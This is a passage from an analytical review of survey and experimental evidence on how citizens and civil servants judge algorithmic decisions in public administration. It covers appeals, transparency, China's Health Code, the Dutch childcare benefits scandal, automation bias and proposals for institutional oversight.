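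In the visa experiment, 5 points of accuracy offset a human decision, but that figure depends on the choices offered, so the Home Office couldn't use it to calculate how much accuracy would make up for less human involvement in practice. The finding that an appeal outweighs the human share of the first decision is more reliable, because an appeal was either available or not, and the finding held for all three kinds of permit.

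None of the three conjoint experiments varied how long people wait, so they can't show how much speed matters. Only the British survey on trust mentioned faster decisions, and it combined them with lower costs and greater consistency. The evidence therefore doesn't show how many weeks people would wait for a human decision, which is what a benefits office with a backlog would most want to know.

### Whether an agency has to choose

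König and colleagues worry that officials who notice how little the public demands transparency will be tempted to introduce opaque systems that perform well. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that those officials would regret it. The two studies present opacity differently. German respondents saw it as one line in a table, with a general warning that biases might go undetected, while British respondents read that nobody could explain the decisions and that critics suspected favouritism. People may not ask for transparency in advance but still be angry about its absence once something goes wrong. If so, conjoint experiments would understate the risk to an agency of leaving safeguards out.

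*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Citizens generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight of AI to self-regulation by companies. The experiment was about rules for AI in general, not its use in public decisions, so someone who wants strict rules for AI companies might still prefer a benefits decision from software tomorrow to one from an official next month.

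Some safeguards also conflict less with efficiency than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. If an official spends 20 minutes on each, the agency pays for more than 33,000 hours of work. If software decides and 3% of people appeal, at two hours per appeal, the agency pays for 6,000 hours. Including a specific reason in each letter costs little once the software can produce it. The British permit experiment suggests that people care more about being able to appeal than about how much of the first decision an official makes, so an agency could offer appeals and still keep most of the savings from automation.

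But the appeal process costs little because few people use it. If the software wrongly refuses 5,000 people and only 1,000 of them appeal, the other 4,000 don't get the money the law entitles them to, and the agency's savings include that money.

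## Do the effects depend on the outcome, the person and the country?

The weights in a conjoint experiment are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether a safeguard matters mainly to people an agency refuses, to supporters of one party, or to citizens who distrust the agency's staff. The evidence on these differences is more limited, and two of the studies are available only as conference abstracts.

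### Winners and losers

Accountability mattered most when people lost something, according to *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026), which reports three survey experiments on public decisions with 1,135 participants in China. When an AI decision benefited citizens, the system's effectiveness mattered more to its perceived legitimacy. How accountability and effectiveness interacted also depended on the outcome, but the article's abstract contains no details of this and no effect sizes.

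This fits the instrumental account, in which people value a safeguard as a way to change a bad decision. It also matches the effect of the appeal in Martin and Waldman's study of firms. An agency that approves nine in ten applications could therefore earn a good average rating through efficiency alone and still seem illegitimate to most of the people it turns down.

The Chinese experiments had fewer than 400 participants each on average. In a single experiment of that size, the effect of accountability would have to differ by about 0.4 points between losses and gains to reach statistical significance, assuming ratings had a standard deviation of 1. Significant results from samples this small tend to overstate the true effect.

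In Germany, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025, *AI Resource Allocation*) tried to make winning and losing feel more personal. They told 929 participants that each would test an AI system with 40 other people. The system allocated kindergarten places, allotment gardens, tasks at work and working-time arrangements. Participants entered their preferences, waited while a countdown simulated the arrival of the others, and then learned whether they had got what they wanted. They did in two of the four cases. Before hearing the result, a third saw no explanation, a third read a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and a third received a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of the group's preferences.

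| Rating | Getting what they wanted | Seeing the task as more mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) | +0.83 | +0.09 |
| Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) | +1.44 | +0.11 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | +0.65 | +0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision (1 to 5) | +0.69 | +0.13 |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 7) | +0.86 | +0.13 |

People who got a favourable decision rated the same procedure 0.83 points fairer than people who got an unfavourable one. When people rate a procedure's fairness, they are evidently also reporting how they feel about the result. This is a good reason to distrust agency satisfaction surveys that compare a generous programme with a strict one.

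The explanations made no clear difference. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model that includes an effect than one that leaves it out. They treated values below 0.2 as conclusive evidence against an effect, and the values for transparency were all close to zero. But a Bayes factor also depends on the range of effect sizes assumed in advance. If that range includes very large effects, a small effect can look like evidence of no effect. With about 310 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of a tenth of a point. It is safer to conclude that these explanations had at most a small effect, far smaller than that of the outcome.

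Esch and colleagues had also expected explanations to matter more to losers, and again found evidence against it. This is compatible with the Chinese result because the two studies tested different safeguards. Accountability gives a loser someone to turn to, while a list of factors only describes the method. Neither German explanation told participants why they in particular had missed out. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, letters giving such individual reasons raised perceived fairness far more than a general rule did. The Eichstätt result is therefore evidence against generic descriptions of a system, but not against individual reasons.

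Participants placed each task on a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical). The averages were all near the middle, from 44 for kindergarten places to 50 for gardens, but individuals disagreed widely. The last column of the table shows how much ratings rose with an increase of one standard deviation, or roughly 28 points, on this scale. The researchers did not randomise these views, and someone who likes AI may call a task mechanical for that reason. Two of the four cases were workplace decisions that involved no public authority.

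### Party, group and trust

When a decision affects someone else, people can judge it by their politics instead of their self-interest. Karpa and Gritsenko examined this in *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?*, a preregistered experiment on automated asylum decisions with 2,040 people in Finland. According to their conference abstract, legitimacy judgements depended strongly on affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of another. Respondents gave sharply negative ratings when features of the system violated their own side's moral expectations, which Karpa and Gritsenko call "moral red flags".

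An average effect may hide opposite reactions among supporters of different parties, just as it may among winners and losers. In the Finnish child protection experiment, transparency and human discretion raised perceived legitimacy among citizens on average, but they may not have done so for supporters of every party.

The abstract doesn't name the parties or the features, so it is hard to distinguish hostility between parties from disagreement about asylum. Someone who wants Finland to admit fewer people may dislike any feature that seems to make approval easier, whatever they think of their political opponents. Asylum is also among the most divisive subjects. Testing the same features in a case about student grants would show whether partisanship affects views of automation generally or only where the parties already disagree about the policy.

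In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) examined sympathy for the people who benefit from vaccine allocation. They surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in March and April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were still scarce. Respondents read that either a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had drawn up a plan that put either teachers or prisoners first. Beforehand, they had rated early vaccination for teachers at 4.31 out of 5 on average, and for prisoners at 2.09.

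Putting prisoners first lowered the legitimacy rating by 0.66 points, from about 3.3 to 2.7. Lünich and Kieslich expected trust to reduce this drop, since people who trust a decision-maker might accept a decision they dislike, but it did not do so for either the commission or the computer. Trust in the decision-maker was also unrelated to the legitimacy rating itself (−0.01, standard error 0.03). General trust in AI, however, was strongly related to whether respondents thought computers were a workable way to distribute vaccines. These results suggest that people can approve of a method and still reject its decisions.

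Lünich and Kieslich conclude that it did not matter who decided. Their analysis only partly supports this, because it seems to assume that putting prisoners first had the same effect under both decision-makers, so it couldn't show whether people resent an unwelcome decision more when it comes from a computer. The legitimacy scale also included agreement and satisfaction with the decision, so part of the 0.66 points reflects the preference for teachers.

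An unpopular allocation can be sound. Prisoners ran a high risk of infection, and there was a reasonable medical case for vaccinating them early. But sometimes the public is angry about a real fault. Lünich and Kieslich describe a Bavarian system that ranked people for vaccination by age. It gave everyone under 80 in the priority group, such as medical staff, a random value between 80 and 100, while people over 80 kept their true age. An 80-year-old therefore ranked below about 95% of the younger people in the group, and few people of that age received an appointment. People would probably have rated the legitimacy of both allocations as low, though only the Bavarian system was faulty.

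### The agency and the country

Trust does seem to matter when people judge the use of an algorithm in general instead of one unwelcome decision. Wenzelburger and colleagues surveyed 2,661 people in Germany about algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, and found that support depended more on trust and the importance of the problem than on performance. Support was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, among respondents who saw algorithms that caught about 90% of cases than among those who saw algorithms that caught about 10%. Predicted support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher at the highest possible level of trust than at the lowest.

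That comparison overstates the effect of trust, however, because few people differ by the full length of the scale. The standard deviation of trust was 0.23 in the policing survey and 0.20 in the medical one, so a typical difference between two people corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 in support, the same as the effect of the difference in performance. The same calculation for the importance of the problem also gives about 0.03. Still, a ninefold improvement in performance had a strikingly small effect. Wenzelburger and colleagues think this was because respondents had nothing to compare the figures with, since each person saw only good algorithms or only bad ones.

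The researchers randomized only performance, so the other results are correlations. One suggests that the demand for transparency depends on the setting. People who wanted open government were less willing to accept the burglary algorithm, but no less willing to accept the skin cancer one. The researchers suggest that people want more openness from a body that can interfere with their liberty, and mention a public debate about police violence at the time of the survey.

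Differences between countries have been smaller than one might expect. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) analysed an autumn 2021 survey of 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. Respondents judged three systems: one that sorted job seekers into groups for training and support, one that estimated the risk that a family would harm a child, and one that used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search. The table gives the average attitude towards each system on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable.

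| System | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Estimating risks to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by the police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Each country was the most favourable of the three towards one system, and the largest gap between countries was 0.20 points. Ratings differed more between systems within a country, by up to 0.58 points in Estonia, though respondents judged each system by somewhat different statements. Kaun and colleagues attribute the national pattern to welfare traditions, such as Sweden's high regard for children's rights, and to Estonia's image of itself as a digital state. These explanations are plausible, but with only three countries and three systems, one could easily explain almost any pattern this way.

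The survey didn't vary transparency or human involvement, so it can't show whether their effects differ between countries. It did find that respondents with more education were more sceptical about sorting job seekers, but in Germany and Sweden they were more favourable towards facial recognition by the police. Kaun and colleagues suspect that educated people don't expect the police to stop them by mistake. If so, a majority may approve of a system because its errors affect other people.

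Kaun and colleagues found that, in nearly every country and scenario, people who trusted public institutions more were less favourable towards automation, which contradicts Wenzelburger and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the choice of statistical model, since Kaun and colleagues compared respondents who held the same view of how suitable automation is for public bodies in general. If trust makes people more open to automation in general, this comparison removes that influence, and the remaining association between trust and support for automation can be negative.

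Trust in an agency may also either raise or lower support for automating its decisions. People who trust an agency may believe that it will use software responsibly, but they may also be content with its staff and see no reason to replace them. Those who distrust the staff may welcome having a machine decide instead. In the Belgian tax experiment, respondents who trusted the tax authorities less expected software to do more to suppress bias.

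### Health Code

Most experiments have found that people rate a decision higher when a human has the final say. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, found the reverse for China's Health Code. Only its abstract is public so far, and it doesn't state the number of respondents, the effect size or whether the researchers assigned the versions at random.

Health Code was a phone app that sorted people by infection risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. Users entered their identity number, address, any symptoms and any contact with infected people. According to Human Rights Watch's *China fighting COVID-19 automated tyranny* (2020), a green code let them go anywhere, a yellow code meant seven days of quarantine and a red code meant fourteen. The app made mistakes from the start. The South China Morning Post's *How big data is dividing the public in China’s coronavirus fight* reported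 that it had given some people in Hangzhou the wrong code, and that the government admitted the algorithm was imperfect. Officials could also intervene at their discretion.

The researchers asked about quarantine decisions in situations where respondents were confident that they posed no risk. A big-data model made the final decision either alone or together with human officials. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials took part, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

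The effect also differed between groups. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural *hukou* (the household registration that limits migrants' access to services in Chinese cities) were more likely to consider the fully automated decision more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party tended to prefer human involvement. The researchers infer that disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while party members have connections that help them benefit from an official's discretion.

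### Distrust of officials and other explanations

People in China had reason to distrust officials who could change a health code. In June 2022, residents of Zhengzhou reported that their codes had switched for no medical reason. The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that this confirmed suspicions that local authorities could use the system to stifle dissent. One resident whose code had been wrong for three days filed a petition against the provincial health committee. People who remember such cases may well prefer a model whose mistakes are unintentional.

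Wenzelburger and colleagues cite similar evidence from Miller and Keiser (2021), who found that citizens who had experienced discrimination preferred algorithmic decisions because they expected them to be fairer. Distrust may also explain why a police officer's judgement added nothing in some British and American experiments. Lünich and Kieslich mention mistrust of other people as a possible reason for preferring a computer, but they did not measure it.

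The effect persisted after controlling for trust in government, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation. A rural migrant can trust the government in Beijing, and even her city's leaders, and still expect the official handling her case to treat her worse than a local resident. Asking migrants how they expect officials to treat people like them would test the explanation better than measuring general trust, but the abstract reports no such question.

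Another possible explanation is that respondents knew the decision was wrong. A model that quarantines a healthy person may lack information, but an official who could have corrected the error and didn't looks careless or hostile. In most other experiments, respondents couldn't tell whether the decision was right, so they could assume that the human had improved it. Human involvement might therefore lower legitimacy in any country once people know that the human missed a mistake. A researcher could test this by telling German respondents that a benefits refusal was wrong and varying whether an official had confirmed it.

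The pandemic may have mattered too. Officials have no special ability to interpret the records of movements and contacts that a model uses to estimate infection risk, and people in the Eichstätt experiment thought better of AI when the task seemed mechanical. *Making sense of algorithms* found that people in China judged Health Code partly by how well others enforced quarantine and entered their data, and partly by how they thought China and other countries were handling the disease. The app strengthened the authorities' legitimacy, which the researchers had not expected. Respondents may have credited the software with controlling the virus and blamed officials for the unpleasant side of quarantine.

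*Power in the Loop* also measures legitimacy in an unusual way, by people's willingness to express discontent, and treats less discontent as more legitimacy. But people may complain about an official because they hope for a result, and stay silent about software because they think nobody would listen, in which case silence would be a sign of resignation. They may also not see anything to protest against. *Rule by algorithm when code displaces law* (University of Cologne, 2026) points out that people can recognise a travel ban as a political act, whereas a QR code that changes colour appears to be a matter of data and science.

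The reported result, however, concerns whether respondents called the decision reasonable, not whether they were willing to complain. This partly avoids the problem of silence, but a quarantine order can be a reasonable response to the available data without being rightful. Fear of criticising officials is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have made respondents more reluctant to call an official's decision unreasonable. If they were afraid, the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

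Known errors, the pandemic and the unusual measure could each explain why human involvement lowered the average rating. They explain less well why party members and ethnic minorities leaned in opposite directions, and that difference is the strongest evidence for distrust of officials as an explanation. But party members also differ from other people in education, age and occupation, and the abstract doesn't say which of these differences the researchers took into account.

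The researchers studied one system in one country and had no democratic comparison, so it is also too early to attribute the result to authoritarian government, as they do. Chinese respondents resemble those elsewhere in other ways. They valued accountability after a loss in the experiments described above, and in Fang, Zhou and Chen's replication, explanations raised their trust. Minority applicants in a democracy may also expect officials to treat them unfairly.

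A preference for automation also does not show that the software treats disadvantaged people fairly. According to Human Rights Watch, Health Code passed users' locations to the police without telling them. A model's data can also lead it to discriminate in ways that the people affected cannot see. A member of a minority who prefers the model may know from experience how officials behave without knowing anything about the model.

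The differences between groups give agencies a reason to let people choose whether an official takes part in their case. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which also applies to state bodies, gives people a right to refuse decisions made without human participation. People who expect an official to help them can use such a right, whereas a rule that puts an official into every case also imposes one on people who expect the official to harm them.

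## Do civil servants accept algorithmic advice, and do they correct it?

Citizens usually rate a decision higher when a human has the final say, but they rarely learn what that human did with the software's output. Civil servants provide the human intervention that reassures the public, and they also have their own opinions of automated decisions, as the Finnish administrators did when they rated a child protection case. They may follow a system they dislike or badly check one they approve of, so their opinions of a system and their use of it need separate evidence.

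### When software manages the staff

When managers use algorithms to make decisions about their employees, civil servants can be in the position citizens are usually in. *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) reports two survey experiments on this, with 109 public employees in the Netherlands and 126 in the United Kingdom. Participants rated the procedural fairness of decisions that differed in complexity. Setting an employee's daily expense allowance was a simple task and assessing an employee's performance was a complex one, according to Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a French-language summary of the research.

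Employees thought it fairer to use an algorithm for simple tasks and a manager, alone or with an algorithm, for complex ones. Their comments suggest this was because they saw algorithms as objective and managers as subjective, but thought judging someone's work takes emotional intelligence that software lacks.

The results for combining an algorithm with a manager are less clear. Nagtegaal's abstract reports that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision can make complex decisions seem fairer. Université Laval reports that the combination improves ratings for simple decisions and does not lower them for complex ones. Neither account mentions the combination lowering ratings.

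The samples were small, and the participants did office work or customer service, so the results may not apply to teachers, nurses or police officers. Nagtegaal also didn't separate technical complexity from moral complexity. A performance review may be hard because it involves many facts, or because people disagree about what good work is. Better software might win employees over in the first case but probably not in the second.

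### Software and professional discretion

*Why do civil servants delegate empathic engagement with clients* reports a preregistered choice experiment in which 300 German civil servants considered whether to leave contact with citizens to AI. Whether the AI would serve clients well mattered most to them, though efficiency gains and their organisation's norms also had some influence. They may have given the answer they thought they should, since Finnish administrators overstated their support for good governance when researchers asked them directly. Still, the result suggests that an agency won't persuade its staff to hand this work to AI by talking only about efficiency.

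Serving clients well means different things in different kinds of work. Huynh (2025) interviewed welfare staff for *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*, a master's thesis on Estonia's welfare system and Denmark's family law agency. Staff who handled benefits mostly applied fixed criteria to data from linked state databases. They liked their existing automation because it was fast and treated applicants consistently, and they were open to more of it as long as humans still oversaw it.

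Staff who provided social services were more sceptical. They assess people who have several problems at once, and they worried that software would miss non-verbal cues, cause unintended harm and take away their professional discretion. Interviewees still suggested using chatbots for routine questions, image recognition for unusual documents and automatic messages between agencies.

This division resembles the one Nagtegaal found between simple and complex tasks, although these officials were judging decisions about other people. Huynh attributes it partly to values, with benefits staff giving more weight to justice and efficiency, and social services staff to equality and welfare. Experience could explain it just as well, because benefits staff already had systems that worked. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations or show how common these views are.

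Civil servants can also keep some discretion after automation in ways that managers did not plan. Huynh cites research on Norwegian welfare offices, where social workers adapted their computer systems or used other channels to get information about clients that the systems left out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not protect the victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes how the tax authorities used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its criteria, to select high-risk applicants for closer inspection. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask the applicants for more information.

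The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded large repayments, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Some families reportedly went bankrupt or broke up, and others suffered mental health problems. Huynh cites a figure of at least 35,000 parents. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

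Human review could fail in a case like this because of automation bias or because of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence", which means following a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, but we can't tell from it which bias was at work. Because the algorithm singled out families with a foreign background, officials who trusted every flag would have accused many of the same people as officials who trusted only the flags that matched their prejudices. Some officials may also have discriminated without being influenced by the software.

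### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used an experiment to separate the two biases. They based it on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score, despite her good reputation. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let go one of three new teachers. Citizens sit on Dutch school boards, so the researchers ran two studies with citizens before a third with civil servants.

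Participants saw a table that gave, for each teacher, a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best, so participants had to decide which source to believe. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

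The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 (605) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 (904) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 (1,345) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens were no more likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from human experts. With both citizen studies combined, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed 4 points. About nine in ten participants went against the score in either case. In the first study's algorithm group, almost as many participants dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation (11.2%) as followed the score, so the score seems to have had little influence.

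That is good evidence against automation bias in this experiment, but the setup made the bias easy to resist. Participants saw the contradictory evidence next to the score and had only one decision to make. An official with many files and a deadline may never open the document that contradicts the software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day. Officials may defer more to their software after it has been right for months.

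The experiment shows that people are willing to override an algorithm, but not that they do so when it is wrong. If the scores were 95% accurate, most participants who ignored them probably dismissed the wrong teacher.

### A Moroccan name

In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants read a typical Dutch name, and others read "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent. The next table gives the percentage who dismissed the teacher.

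| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence. Because the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant, they conclude that algorithms do not remove it.

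The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The combined effect is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction. A two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Nearly all of the effect comes from participants who received the score from human experts. Among those who received it from an algorithm, the name made a difference of one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The citizen study therefore can't show whether people follow algorithms as selectively as they follow experts, or not selectively at all.

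The effect was reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than the one with the Dutch name (8.3%). They also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government a few weeks earlier. When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal.

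The scandal is a plausible explanation, because it gave officials reason to be wary of both algorithms and discrimination. Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. But nobody surveyed these officials before the scandal, so they may always have been more careful than the citizens. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly because they belonged to a survey panel run by a government-owned organisation.

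Alon-Barkat and Busuioc support their explanation with results from officials who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. In this group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that was not significant. But the group had only 498 people. The gap was about 2 percentage points for these officials and 5 for the rest, according to a rough calculation that assumes the group was split evenly between the two sources. The 3-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance.

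The survey took place when the subject was in the news almost daily. If the scandal did make officials more careful, the effect may fade, so agencies can't rely on it to keep reviewers alert.

### Police officers and their intuition

School boards and civil servants from various ministries had no special knowledge of the three teachers. Selten and colleagues studied 124 Dutch police officers, who did have relevant experience. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to cut off the offender. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had learned from interviews with officers where they would expect to wait. Cash machine robbers, for instance, nearly always escape in fast cars on a main road, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway.

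The system recommended either the expected place or the other one, and in some versions it added a brief explanation. The table shows how much officers trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation goes against the officer's intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation matches it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points less when it went against their intuition. The explanation had no significant effect on trust (0.13 points), although with so few officers the true effect could be as large as 0.4. Dutch citizens had trusted a police recommendation more when it came with an explanation. Officers may have had less need for an explanation because they could compare the advice with what they already knew.

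Even unexpected recommendations scored above the midpoint of 4 for trust, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The two groups without an explanation differed in their general trust in technology by up to 0.6 points in the same direction. The researchers doubt that this influenced the result much, but it could account for part of the gap. Their main analysis shows only a correlation between trust and behaviour. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds that an officer followed the recommendation, and this result was barely significant.

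The experiment nevertheless reveals a limit to human review. Officers are likely to catch a mistake that looks odd to them, such as a recommendation to guard a dead end, but much less likely to catch one that fits their police experience. Software trained on past police work will tend to make the second kind of mistake, because its data contain the habits and prejudices of earlier officers. Selten and colleagues also note that a carefully designed, unbiased system may fail to change a biased officer's mind.

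### Why an override is not a correction

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that most rules on human oversight of algorithms assume an ability to oversee them that people don't have. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

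An agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who signs everything. Giving officials discretion prevents this only if they use it well, and Green finds that they mostly don't. London police officers testing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges in several places made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

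Documents that call for meaningful oversight also say that reviewers should understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But in the studies Green cites, explanations did not help people judge an algorithm's advice, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

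The number of overrides doesn't show how well officials review decisions, although some guidance treats a decision as automated if they agree with the software too often. Suppose that software handles 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong, and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors but also overrides 5% of the correct results. The reviewer corrects 80 errors and introduces 45 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 65. If better software gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 16 errors and introduces 49, so the total rises from 20 to 53. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and that becomes harder as the software improves.

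Green makes the related point that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green describes this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's phrase "ironies of automation".

However, much of his evidence comes from laboratory studies in which the aim was to predict accurately, and review has other purposes too. If a benefits office lets officials override refusals but not approvals, the 49 new errors in the example would be payments to people who did not qualify. A government might accept those errors in order to help 16 families whom the software had wrongly refused. Bad overrides are also hard to distinguish from those based on good information that the software lacked. A judge who detains a defendant with a low score may have read about a threat in the file, although that can't easily explain why judges treated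 Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

Green also cites some contrary evidence, an evaluation of a screening tool for child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Together with the London and American cases, this suggests that the quality of review varies with the task and the setting. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), two of whom had worked on the police experiment, describe the aim as appropriate reliance, in which an officer neither stubbornly rejects recommendations nor complacently accepts them. An agency can find out whether its staff achieve this only by checking their overrides against the right answers.

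### Proof before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which shifts the burden of proof to the agency rather than removing the human and leaving the software to decide. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and show with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. It must then publish this justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the justification has passed a democratic review. If the agency can't show that the oversight works, it can't cite that oversight to defend a system that would be unacceptable without it.

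An agency could gather that evidence without putting applicants at risk. It could give reviewers old files for which independent experts have established the right answer, leave the software's errors in, and count how many errors the reviewers correct and how many they add. It could also compare review procedures. Green cites studies in which people used algorithmic advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it, and the agency could test whether this improves decisions enough to justify the extra time.

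Such a test would still overstate how well reviewers perform, because people are more careful when they know someone is checking them. An agency could reduce this problem by mixing some of the test files into the normal workload and repeating the test every year. Repeating it would also show whether reviewers defer more to the system as they get used to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect this but could not test it with a single decision.

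The proposal sets a stricter standard for new software than for existing practice, since no agency has to prove that its officials decide well without it. If officials decide badly, a strict test could delay a system that would have treated people better. A fair test would therefore compare the same officials with and without the software. Green comes close to proposing this when he asks for evidence that an algorithm improves human decisions.

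### Who gets the blame, and who gets the trust

Weak review also affects who is held responsible for mistakes. When the Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system bore more responsibility than the officers who used it, but were easy to overlook because a human operator was involved.

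Officials often have little say in whether they take on this role. Huynh reviews Swedish studies in which caseworkers learned only late that they would have to monitor automated processes, and had neither the training nor the wish to do so. An agency that assigns the work this way formally has human oversight and someone to blame for errors, but it has little reason to expect that person to find them.

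The public can't easily tell careful human review from poor review. In the experiments on courts, even a judge who barely examined the case reassured people. An agency can therefore gain the public's trust immediately. Poor review then harms people who can't prove that their case was among the mistakes, as with the Dutch parents whose applications were also checked by officials.

The same problem could weaken the democratic review in Green's proposal. Elected representatives and citizens who find a human signature reassuring may approve a system because it has one, so the written justification should state how many errors human reviewers corrected and how many they introduced.
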